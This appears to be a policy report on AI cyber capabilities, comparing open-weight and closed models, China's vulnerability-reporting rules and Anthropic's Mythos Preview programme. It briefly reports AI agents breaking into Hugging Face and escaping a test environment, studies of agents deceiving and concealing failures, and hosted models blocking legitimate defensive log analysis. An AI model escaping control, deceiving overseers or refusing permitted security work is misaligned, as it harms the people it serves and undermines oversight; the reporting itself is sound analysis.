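| Leading models, January to September 2025 | UK AISI | Cyber | 6–10 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | CAISI | Overall capability | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall capability | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
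| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI's parent body, NIST | Cyber | 4 months |

The overall figure for DeepSeek V4-Pro is from CAISI (2026), which evaluated the model that spring. In June, Andrew Strait, a senior UK AISI official, said that open models might be only five to seven months behind (quoted in Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data that put the gap for AI in general at four to eight months.

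The agreement between CAISI and UK AISI on GLM-5.2 is fairly good evidence, because they used different cyber tasks. UK AISI is less confident in its network result than in its short-task results, because it has fewer simulated networks. When a model stopped partway through the network, the testers couldn't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of a long plan. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a real attack on a well-run company would be harder. But UK AISI did little to improve the open-weight models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

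The four-month lag also may not hold for every new closed model. UK AISI's comparison models came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which produced some of the largest jumps in cyber capability the institute had seen. UK AISI warned that the July results could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps.

Price may matter to attackers as much as the last few months of capability gains. At the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker looking for poorly defended targets could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

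### Kimi K3

Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the UK and US governments released the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which they updated on 12 August. Other countries therefore had an independent result a few days before the planned release of the weights, but neither tester had the power to delay that release.

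Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while leading American models averaged 76.2%. GLM-5.2 scored 24% in this comparison, slightly more than in CAISI's earlier report. The gap with the American models was widest at the most dangerous step, where an exploit lets the attacker run any code on the target. The best American models reached this step on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities, while Kimi K3 did not reach it on any.

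Kimi K3 did better against the simulated network, reaching step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way into the network. That finding is probably a more useful warning for a small hospital than the ExploitBench score, because an attacker may not need a new browser exploit to get in.

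The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. Because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, the testers ran only some of their usual cyber evaluations. They based its overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone, so that score is less certain than the other models' scores.

According to RANE (2026), the American research organisation Frontier Security announced in August that Kimi K3 had escaped from an isolated test environment built with UK AISI's software.

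### How long defenders have

If the recent lag holds, then after an American developer announces a restricted model with a new cyber capability, an open-weight model will have a similar capability four to seven months later. Attackers can then use it without a provider monitoring them.

Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but said it would hold back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic then gave both models 410 attempts on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On this benchmark, a capability that Anthropic had restricted in April was available for download four to five months later.

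Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for restricting such models, so its results deserve some caution. It also reported a weaker result on a private test of 100 tasks, where GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in only 4%, although GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did. In one experiment, Anthropic had the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash build a working exploit from two vulnerabilities that were already public. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention, eight hours of the model's work and $20.40.

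Independent testers were also impressed, but less so. The security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Irregular also examined successful runs in which GLM-5.3 looked for vulnerabilities in open-source code. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that the model had used code reconstructed from memory in about 80% of them, so it may have been remembering some vulnerabilities instead of discovering them. GLM-5.3 could nearly match Mythos Preview on one test and still be about four months behind because the leading American models had improved in the meantime.

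Month 0 is open to dispute because, for some skills, Mythos Preview was not the only closed model at the frontier in April. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes critics who pointed out that GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. CAISI's scores partly support them, since GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag problems but worse on exploits.

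Defenders can't use the whole lag, because they need time to get access to a model, find vulnerabilities, write patches and persuade customers to install them. The table shows how much time three organisations would have left when the open-weight model arrived, assuming that finding and patching takes three months and installation one more. A negative number means attackers would have the model before the organisation had finished.

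| When the defender gets a capable model | Protected by | Time left with a 4-month lag | Time left with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0, as a partner of the developer | Month 4 | 0 months | 3 months |
| Month 2 | Month 6 | −2 months | 1 month |
| Only when the open-weight model arrives | Month 8 or 11 | −4 months | −4 months |

The assumed repair times are only an example, and old industrial equipment could take much longer. But the table shows why access matters so much, because with a four-month lag even the developer's partners would have no time to spare. Z.ai's delay gives defenders who are waiting to install patches two more weeks. It was most useful to the vetted security partners who tested the model during that time.

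Capability disclosure can help organisations that never get access to the model. If a developer says in month 0 that its model can break into ordinary company networks, a hospital can start replacing weak passwords and disconnecting old equipment that day. Waiting until month 2 would give the hospital two months less to prepare, because developers of open-weight models keep working in the meantime.

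CAISI found no cyber scores from Z.ai for GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai did publish GLM-5.3's results on two cyber benchmarks, though no new Chinese law required it to. The company still released the model's weights, under a licence that allows almost any use.

### Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2

The best-documented defensive use of GLM-5.2 came within a month of its release. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the site's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion. Hugging Face's staff then had to work out what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events.

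Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's staff first sent the attack log to leading commercial models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own servers, which kept the log and the credentials in it inside the company. They used the model to reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys, in hours rather than the usual days.

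Hugging Face chose GLM-5.2, though it was not the most capable model available, because it would do work that hosted models blocked. CAISI had listed a similar tendency to comply among its concerns. Others have had the same problem with hosted models. A security practitioner told SC Media that he still used Opus 4.6 because newer models increasingly blocked legitimate analysis of exploits.

Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own servers before an attack. Providers of hosted models could solve part of the problem by approving security teams in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register before using the models that are most capable of exploiting vulnerabilities. But a small company may not think of registering until it is under attack, and registration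 would not prevent the provider from seeing the company's stolen passwords.

The case supports open weights more strongly than it supports publishing the most dangerous capabilities. Reading an attacker's log requires a model that will examine malicious code and follow a long sequence of events, but it may not require one that can build a browser exploit. If Moonshot has reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's offensive ability without making it refuse defensive work, a model like that might have served Hugging Face just as well and been less useful to its attackers.

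### Whether AI attacks come from Chinese models

On 12 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said that a Chinese model had been used to disable refrigerators in French supermarkets. According to The Straits Times' *Bessent ties attacks on French fridges to Chinese AI model*, he called it "the Iranians using a Chinese model" and said Chinese models were dangerous because they lacked guardrails. Eight days later he told CNBC that any AI-based attack seen today originates in Chinese models, according to a Brazilian report, Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*.

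France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, said Iranian military hackers had taken over refrigeration controllers at around 700 shops. As evidence, it cited the infrastructure they used, a link to a propaganda outlet and traces of Farsi, according to KJZZ's *Iran denies it was behind cyber fridge attacks targeting France* (2026). Iran denied responsibility. None of this evidence shows that the attackers used an AI model, let alone which one.

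The attack may not have required much AI. The controllers were connected to the internet so that contractors could check temperatures remotely, and the hackers got in and changed the settings. In response, China's Ministry of State Security recommended strong passwords and fewer controllers exposed to the internet. Iran could still have used a Chinese model to find targets or write code, and the American government may have intelligence that it can't publish. *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes a professor who objected that Bessent had offered no public technical evidence. The objection is fair, although the newspaper has an interest in the matter.

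Bessent's broader claim is wrong. Sherman (2026) recounts in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that the agents that broke into Hugging Face, an American company, ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model. A Chinese model helped to investigate the break-in. The incident was a loss of control during testing, so it doesn't show which models criminals and states choose. However, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude, an American model, against about thirty organisations.

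His remark about guardrails is partly right. GLM-5.2 did have safeguards, and it refused most openly malicious requests. But neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3 declined to build exploits in government tests. By September Reuters had also identified at least 20 studies documenting deception, concealed failures or attempts to get around restrictions by agents running on Chinese models. It found no evidence that these agents had independently escaped their operators' control, unlike those in the American incidents.

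Bessent also argued that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead because this was the best defence against Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A longer lead would give defenders more time only if they could use the leading models, and Hugging Face's investigators were unable to use them.

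Counts of documented cases can't show which models attackers prefer. Anthropic could report the misuse of Claude because the hackers' requests passed through its servers. If they had downloaded GLM-5.2 instead, Z.ai would have seen nothing, and investigators would have had to infer the model from what the attackers left behind. Public records therefore probably understate the misuse of open-weight models, most of which may be Chinese simply because Chinese companies publish so many of the best ones.

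Incident reports may not fill this gap. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police and the public within days, but it could not say which model had carried out the attack. OpenAI, which had run the agents, supplied that information. If an unknown group had been running a downloaded model, no company could have told Hugging Face which model it was.

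## China's 2021 rules on reporting software vulnerabilities

Rules from 2021 largely determine who else may learn about a software vulnerability when someone in China finds one. The Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products require the maker of a flawed product to tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, often before a patch exists. No American law gives the US government such early notice, and the European equivalent covers far fewer flaws. American researchers and officials say that Chinese state hackers use what companies report. They have good evidence of a route from the ministry's database to the hackers, but much less evidence that particular flaws reached the hackers that way.

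### Who must report, and whom they may tell

The industry ministry, the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Public Security issued the rules on 12 July 2021, and they took effect on 1 September, according to Mok's *Provisions on the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (2021). Duan and Xie (2021), in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, set out the duties of each group:

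- Providers of network products, meaning hardware and software, must check a suspected flaw at once, fix it promptly and file it with the ministry within two days. If the flaw is in a component from another company, they must tell that company too.
- Network operators must check and repair flaws in their own systems.
- People who search for flaws or publish them must follow limits on what they disclose, to whom and when.

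The rules only "encourage" everyone else to report a flaw to the product's maker and to state databases.

Lawyers disagree about whether network operators, a category that includes almost any company in China with a website, must report vulnerabilities to the authorities. Linklaters' *US-China Tech* (2022) finds no firm duty to do so, while Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) applies the two-day deadline to them as well. Under Chambers' reading, a Chinese bank that notices a flaw in an American database program has to tell the ministry, whereas under Linklaters' reading it can tell only the American company.

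The limits on publication resemble coordinated disclosure, but they give the state a role. Researchers may not publish a flaw before the maker has dealt with it. For earlier publication, they must assess the case with the maker and report it to the industry ministry and the police, who then handle publication. Researchers may not release attack tools or exaggerate a flaw's danger, and they must include a remedy when they publish. During major national events, they also need police approval to publish.

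The rules also bar researchers from giving unpublished details of a vulnerability to any person or organisation abroad except the product's maker. Schneier (2021), in *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits*, pointed out that this blocks the trade in cyberweapons but still lets Chinese researchers warn foreign software companies. But the restriction also stops them from warning a foreign government or foreign hospitals that use the software.

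The authorities can fine a provider up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) if it refuses to correct a violation or if the violation has severe consequences. This is a small sum for a large company. The authorities can impose harsher penalties on companies that research and publish flaws, including suspending their business or revoking their licences.

Linklaters thinks the rules cover the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies but not companies registered abroad. These subsidiaries can face a conflict with American law, because since 2022 American companies have needed a licence from the US Commerce Department before sharing vulnerability details with Chinese entities connected to the government. The Chinese rules give subsidiaries two days to report a flaw to the ministry, but the licence may take longer. Microsoft warned that the American rule would discourage cooperation on security, but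 the Commerce Department declined to change it.

### The path of one vulnerability

Suppose a researcher at a Chinese security company finds a zero-day in a factory controller whose manufacturer has a Chinese subsidiary. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, uses regulations, membership lists and the websites of vulnerability databases to reconstruct what would happen next.

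1. The researcher tells the manufacturer, as the rules encourage.
2. Within two days, the manufacturer's subsidiary files the flaw with the industry ministry's National Vulnerability Database. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists what the filing must contain, including the product's name, model and version, the flaw's technical characteristics, and the harm it could do.
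3. The ministry passes the information to a notification centre run by the police and to CNCERT, the national cyber emergency team.
4. CNCERT runs a separate database and shares reports with "technology collaboration organisations", which are supposed to use them to protect their customers. One of these organisations is the Beijing office of the 13th Bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Another is Topsec, a military contractor connected to the hack of the American insurer Anthem.
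5. The manufacturer releases a patch, and CNCERT's database can then publish the flaw.

The rules require the manufacturer to report a flaw to the state within two days, but to fix it only "in a timely manner". During any delay, the intelligence service could have a working description of a flaw that the controller's users don't know about.

Chinese defenders could also benefit from this delay. Before a patch arrived, security companies with access to the reports could write rules to detect attacks. Cary and Del Rosso think this could give China an advantage over the United States, where security companies usually learn of a flaw when it becomes public or when someone attacks their customers. They could not confirm how many companies see the reports, because only Chinese nationals with a Chinese telephone number can use the ministry's database.

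The Ministry of State Security can also get vulnerability reports more directly, through its own database, the China National Vulnerability Database of Information Security. It runs the database through the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. The 2021 rules encourage people to report to this database, among others. The centre also helps to write China's AI safety standards, through its vice-chair on TC260's working group.

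By 2023, 151 companies had agreed to supply vulnerabilities to the intelligence service's database. A company in the top tier must employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. Cary and Del Rosso calculated that if all the companies met their quotas, they would together employ at least 1,190 researchers and supply at least 1,955 flaws a year, including 141 critical ones. These totals are not counts of actual submissions. Companies submit the flaws under voluntary partnership agreements, so repealing the 2021 rules would not stop the submissions.

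### Evidence that state hackers use the reports

The best statistical evidence predates the rules. In 2017, the security company Recorded Future found that the intelligence service's database was publishing some of the most serious flaws unusually late. It concluded that the service was probably giving them to its hackers first. According to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*, Recorded Future also found that the service had altered details of its past disclosures. Recorded Future observed the delays and alterations but only inferred that the flaws went to hackers, which is a reasonable inference about a database run by an intelligence service.

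Cary and Del Rosso examined flaws in industrial control systems, which run factories and power stations, for the period after 2021. CNCERT's database had published a few hundred of these flaws a year between 2018 and 2020, but published only ten in 2022. The researchers suspect that the ministry was not passing reports on to manufacturers. Waiting for patches could explain some delay, but if the ministry had been telling manufacturers about flaws, patches should have followed and the database should have published the flaws later. One foreign manufacturer told the researchers that it reported its own flaws to the ministry and received no reports in return, while reports from Chinese researchers fell sharply.

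Those findings suggest that defenders were learning less, but they don't show that attackers were learning more. Chinese researchers may have had other reasons to send fewer reports abroad. In 2017, Beijing stopped them from attending foreign hacking competitions, and before the 2021 rules, American restrictions on some Chinese companies had reduced what those companies reported.

Microsoft reported in its *Digital Defense Report 2022* that hacking groups based in China were using more zero-days, and called this a "likely" result of the new rules. Microsoft could see the increase because it monitors attacks on many computers, but it inferred the cause from the timing. Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data doesn't establish a trend. The groups could have improved their own research or bought more flaws in the same period.

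Other sources state this conclusion more firmly. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China’s Cyber Capabilities* (2022) says that the Ministry of State Security exploits vulnerabilities submitted to the government. The commission advises the US Congress and hears from former intelligence officials, so it may have good grounds for this claim. Recorded Future's *China’s Zero-Day Pipeline* says that the rules and other programmes "likely" sustain one of the world's largest reserves of exploitable flaws. But neither Microsoft nor Cary and Del Rosso trace any flaw from a filing under the 2021 rules to an attack.

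#### Alibaba Cloud and Log4Shell

In late 2021 a researcher at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool used in software worldwide. He reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains Log4j, as coordinated disclosure recommends. In December China's industry ministry suspended an information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to it.

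Cary and Del Rosso infer that companies must report flaws they find in other companies' products, although the text seems only to encourage this. A narrower explanation is that Alibaba Cloud's own products may have contained Log4j, and therefore the flaw, in which case the rules would have bound the company as their provider. Either way, a Chinese company that finds a serious flaw in foreign software now has good reason to tell the ministry as soon as it tells the maker.

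The case isn't evidence that state hackers got Log4Shell early. The ministry was angry because it had learned of the flaw late.

#### Microsoft and the SharePoint attacks

In July 2025 hackers used flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to break into more than 400 organisations, including the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons. Microsoft blamed Chinese state hackers. It also investigated whether the hackers had learned of the flaws through the Microsoft Active Protections Program, which gives security companies early details of flaws so they can protect their customers. At least a dozen members were Chinese, and members received the details at least 24 hours before the public, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025).

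Microsoft has not publicly established a leak. Its spokesman said there were "multiple working theories on the cause". The Chinese embassy in Washington said it was not familiar with the suspected leaks and called for countries to address cybersecurity together.

The 2021 rules would not clearly have forced a member to pass on Microsoft's warning, because the flaws were in Microsoft's product and Microsoft was therefore the provider. A member warned only 24 hours before the patch could also have waited until it came out and still met a two-day deadline. Microsoft had suspected Chinese members of leaks before the rules took effect. It accused a company in Hangzhou of leaking in 2012, and suspected at least two others of doing so before a hacking campaign against its Exchange email servers in early 2021. A Chinese company may leak because of pressure from the intelligence service, a contract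 with it, or carelessness. Dakota Cary, who co-wrote *Sleight of hand*, said that the companies "have to respond to incentives from the government".

Microsoft nevertheless cited the reporting duty when it changed the programme. Members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government no longer get code that demonstrates a flaw, only a general description when Microsoft releases the patch. Chinese customers of those security companies are therefore less protected in the first hours after a patch, when attackers study it to work out the flaw. The claim about weak disclosure duties does not account for this harm, which results from China's strict duty to inform the state.

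### Early notice in Europe and the United States

One reply to the criticism is that every government wants to know about vulnerabilities early. The EU and the United States both have formal ways to learn about flaws before the public does, and American agencies keep some flaws secret for intelligence and military use.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers that sell software or connected devices in the EU to report any vulnerability that they know attackers are exploiting. A manufacturer has 24 hours to send a warning, 72 hours to send a fuller notice, and 14 days after a fix is available to send a final report. The reports go to a national cyber response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

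The American Vulnerabilities Equities Process deals with flaws that the government already has, and doesn't require private companies or researchers to report anything. When an agency finds or acquires a flaw that is not publicly known, a board of officials from several agencies decides whether to tell the software's maker or keep the flaw secret for intelligence, military or police work. The board's charter, which the White House published in 2017, favours disclosure in most cases but exempts some flaws, including ones covered by agreements with the partners who supplied them.

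| | Chinese rules of 2021 | EU Cyber Resilience Act | US Vulnerabilities Equities Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of network products | Manufacturers selling in the EU | Government agencies |
| Which flaws | Any in the provider's products | Those that attackers are exploiting | Secret flaws that an agency has found or acquired |
| First deadline | Two days | 24 hours | None for companies |
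| First recipient | Industry ministry | National response team and ENISA | A board of government agencies |
| Published process for keeping a flaw secret for offensive use | None | None | Yes |

The most important difference between the two laws is probably the kind of flaw they cover. The European deadline is shorter than the Chinese one, but it applies to flaws that an attacker already has. These are less useful to a spy, since victims may already be looking for the attack. A flaw reported under the Chinese rules may be known only to its finder and the maker, so it is much more valuable to a hacker, and defenders have less need for a government's help right away.

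The Chinese and European rules also differ in who sees a report afterwards. ENISA doesn't carry out hacking operations, though a national response team may work closely with a government that does. Partly for this reason, dozens of security experts objected to a draft of the European Act in 2023 and asked for an explicit ban on using the reports for surveillance or attack. In China, CNCERT's partners already include an office of the intelligence service.

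The European and Chinese duties could conflict. A Chinese router manufacturer that learned of an attack on its European customers would have to warn a European authority within one day and its own ministry within two. Duan and Xie list the ban on passing details abroad among the limits for people who research and publish flaws, so it may not apply to a manufacturer reporting on its own product. But the ban's only exception is for passing details to the product's maker, not to foreign authorities. Many large Chinese companies both make products and research flaws, so the ban could still apply to them.

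The United States can less easily claim that its intentions differ from China's. DeSombre Bernsen (2025), in *Crash (exploit) and burn*, treats zero-days as a strategic resource for both countries and asks whether American agencies can acquire enough of them. Uren (2025), in *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines*, explains that the report suggests Washington needs to strengthen its supply of exploits to remain competitive. An American agency that buys a zero-day and keeps it secret leaves the software's users as exposed as a Chinese agency does.

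The Chinese government differs from the American government mainly in how it learns of software flaws. An American researcher who finds a flaw can tell the maker, sell it to a government contractor or do nothing. A Chinese provider that finds a flaw in its own product must report it to the state, and researchers may not tell foreign authorities. The American government also has a published procedure for weighing the harm of not disclosing a flaw, but the procedure operates in secret, so outsiders can't check how well it works.

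Cary and Del Rosso argue that the United States should not copy China's reporting requirement. They note that software makers patched flaws in an average of nine days in 2018 and 2019, and that the American government has neither the authority nor the capacity to defend private networks in that time. This gives them reason to doubt that China's motives are defensive. The argument is weaker for China, where the state works much more closely with companies and has services to help some of them patch. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told The Record that a government that collects unpatched flaws creates a single target for other states' hackers, who could steal all the flaws at once. This objection applies to any country. Europe's narrower requirement reduces the risk but does not remove it.

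### When AI finds vulnerabilities in bulk

Governments wrote these rules when finding a serious flaw usually took a skilled person days or weeks. In 2026 the Chinese security company 360 announced that its AI system was finding thousands of them. 360 is an interesting test of the rules because its chief executive said in 2017 that vulnerabilities were "important strategic resources" that "should stay in China".

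The company said its system had at first found close to 1,000 flaws in products such as Windows, Office, Android and the AI agent OpenClaw. In June, its founder, Zhou Hongyi, raised the figure to 3,432, of which the Chinese authorities had confirmed 105, or about 3%, according to The Straits Times' *China’s 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). The total exceeds the minimum that all 151 suppliers together had to supply to the intelligence service's database in 2023. But Reuters could not verify any of the claims, and the unconfirmed findings may include duplicates, harmless errors and flaws that someone had already reported.

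There are reasons to doubt 360's claims. SecurityWeek reports that 360 claimed credit for finding a flaw in the core of Windows that Microsoft credits to researchers from Taiwan and South Korea. Eugenio Benincasa, who studies Chinese hacking at ETH Zurich, told SecurityWeek that 360's system looked closer to Google's Big Sleep, which speeds up separate stages of the search, than to Anthropic's Mythos. Even so, he thinks the underlying capability is maturing, and he told Insurance Journal in *China's 360 Hunts Software Flaws With AI, Echoing Mythos* (2026) that AI was becoming "something closer to a scalable engine for vulnerability research".

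Limited evidence suggests that 360 reported findings to both the Chinese state and at least one foreign software maker. According to a promotional article on TechBullion, findings sent to China's national databases carry identifiers from those databases, including the one run by the Ministry of State Security. The article also says that Microsoft acknowledged 360's report of a critical flaw in Office that had gone unnoticed for eight years. The acknowledgement doesn't show whether Microsoft learned of the flaw before the Chinese state did. The published totals don't show whether 360 told anyone about the thousands of findings that the authorities have not confirmed.

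Finding flaws in bulk would lengthen the state's head start even if every company followed the rules. Suppose a maker takes nine days to patch a flaw and reports it to the ministry on the second day. The ministry then knows about it a week before users can protect themselves. If an AI system finds 1,000 real flaws in the maker's products at once, and the maker can patch 20 a week, patching them all would take 50 weeks. The maker would still report them all on the second day, so the ministry would know about the average flaw for nearly half a year before it is patched. Hackers with access to the list could choose the flaws due to be patched last.

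The reporting deadline is harder to apply when an AI system looks for flaws. A provider has to check a suspected flaw at once and file within two days, but an AI system might flag thousands overnight, most of them wrongly. If the two days start when the system flags a flaw, the ministry will receive many false reports. If they start when an engineer confirms it, a company could delay filing by confirming slowly.

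AI also makes stored flaws less reliable for attackers. Companies that run similar models on the same software are likely to find some of the same flaws, so a flaw that one company keeps secret can become useless when another reports it to the maker. The Ministry of State Security could also run an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 on foreign software and depend less on reports from companies. It would still learn from the reports which flaws makers already know about, and therefore which of its own to use before a patch arrives. This advantage is speculative, but it would last even if the state could find every flaw without help.

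A sudden increase in flaws found by AI would strain the European and American systems in different ways. Most flaws that an AI system finds have not yet been used in an attack, so the Cyber Resilience Act would not require makers to report them, and European authorities would not learn about most of them. In the United States, a board designed to weigh flaws individually could not discuss thousands of them carefully. It would have to automate some decisions or disclose whole classes of flaws by default.

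Zhou presents 360's system as a response to American power. He warned of "one-way transparency" if American companies could search the world's software with Mythos and Chinese companies had nothing similar. The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* describes his argument as nuclear deterrence applied to cyberspace. The comparison is imperfect because a zero-day, unlike a missile, stops working once the enemy learns of it and patches it. A state that wanted to deter others with its zero-days would have to keep them secret, which would leave its own users of the same software exposed.

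The ban on sharing details abroad also limits what Chinese AI developers can prove about their models. A company like Z.ai could announce that its model had found 500 zero-days, just as 360 has announced its own total, but it could not give UK AISI or CAISI the unpublished details to check. Foreign testers would have to wait for the patches, or test the model themselves if its developer released the weights.

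## Claude Mythos Preview and the vulnerabilities it found

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, and that the company did not plan to release the model to the public. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to look for flaws in the software they build or run, and it reported flaws in open-source software privately to the maintainers. Chinese companies learned what the model could do on the same day as the rest of the public, but could not use it to check their own systems.

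### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which launched the access programme of that name, describes Claude Mythos Preview as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The model had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it.

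Anthropic gave two main reasons for withholding the model. It expected other developers to reach similar capabilities soon, perhaps without deploying them safely, and wanted to give defenders a head start. It also had no safeguards that could reliably block the model's most dangerous outputs. The company attributed the model's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning, so any developer that improves those skills may produce a similar model, even without intending to.

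These were a company's claims about its own product, but UK AISI tested the model independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated attack on a company network. It finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

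A newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same network in six of ten attempts, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which the earlier version had never finished, in three of ten attempts. If a developer discloses a model's abilities only at launch, the published results may therefore stop describing the model accurately. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks after someone had given it access, and it later concluded the same about Kimi K3.

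### Who got access

Anthropic named eleven partners at launch, all American: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

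In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. The company estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. Glasswing's 200 or so members were at most about one in a thousand of that group, and most countries had no member.

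No Chinese organisation is among the named partners, and Anthropic's description of the project makes a Chinese member unlikely. It called cybersecurity a priority for "democratic states" and said the United States and its allies had to keep a decisive lead in AI. There was also a practical reason to exclude Chinese software makers, because Chinese law would have required them to tell the industry ministry within two days about any flaw they found in their own products with Mythos Preview. But the exclusion left Chinese hospitals and power companies using software from those makers that the model had not checked.

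Even the partners had to keep their findings inside the programme until Anthropic changed the terms in May, according to Quartz (2026), which cited Reuters. They could then tell regulators, open-source maintainers and the public, provided they followed responsible disclosure. Around the same time, Anthropic was preparing to brief the Financial Stability Board on flaws in financial infrastructure, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. The Board coordinates financial regulators internationally and its members include Chinese authorities, so the briefing could have given Beijing some information it was not getting through Glasswing.

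On 6 October Anthropic opened a wider programme with three levels of access. Security teams can apply, and Glasswing members move into one of the levels.

### How many vulnerabilities Anthropic reported, and how many have patches

Over 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview found were unpatched when Anthropic announced the model. The company has since published a running count of its reports to open-source projects. Coopersmith (2026) copied the May figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

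| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Vulnerabilities patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The figures include flaws found by other Claude models but exclude those that partners found in their own software, which are probably more numerous. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in the first weeks. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws of all severities, and Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of the Firefox browser. Anthropic did not say how many of the ten thousand the partners had fixed.

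Outsiders have criticised the low number of patches. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, wrote that there was "something fishy" about the data and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without publishing the details. About five months after the launch, the security company VulnCheck calculated that maintainers had fixed 202 of 26,153 findings, or 0.8%. That percentage is too harsh, because most of the findings were candidates that no person had yet checked. The share of *reported* flaws with a patch is a fairer measure, but it is still low.

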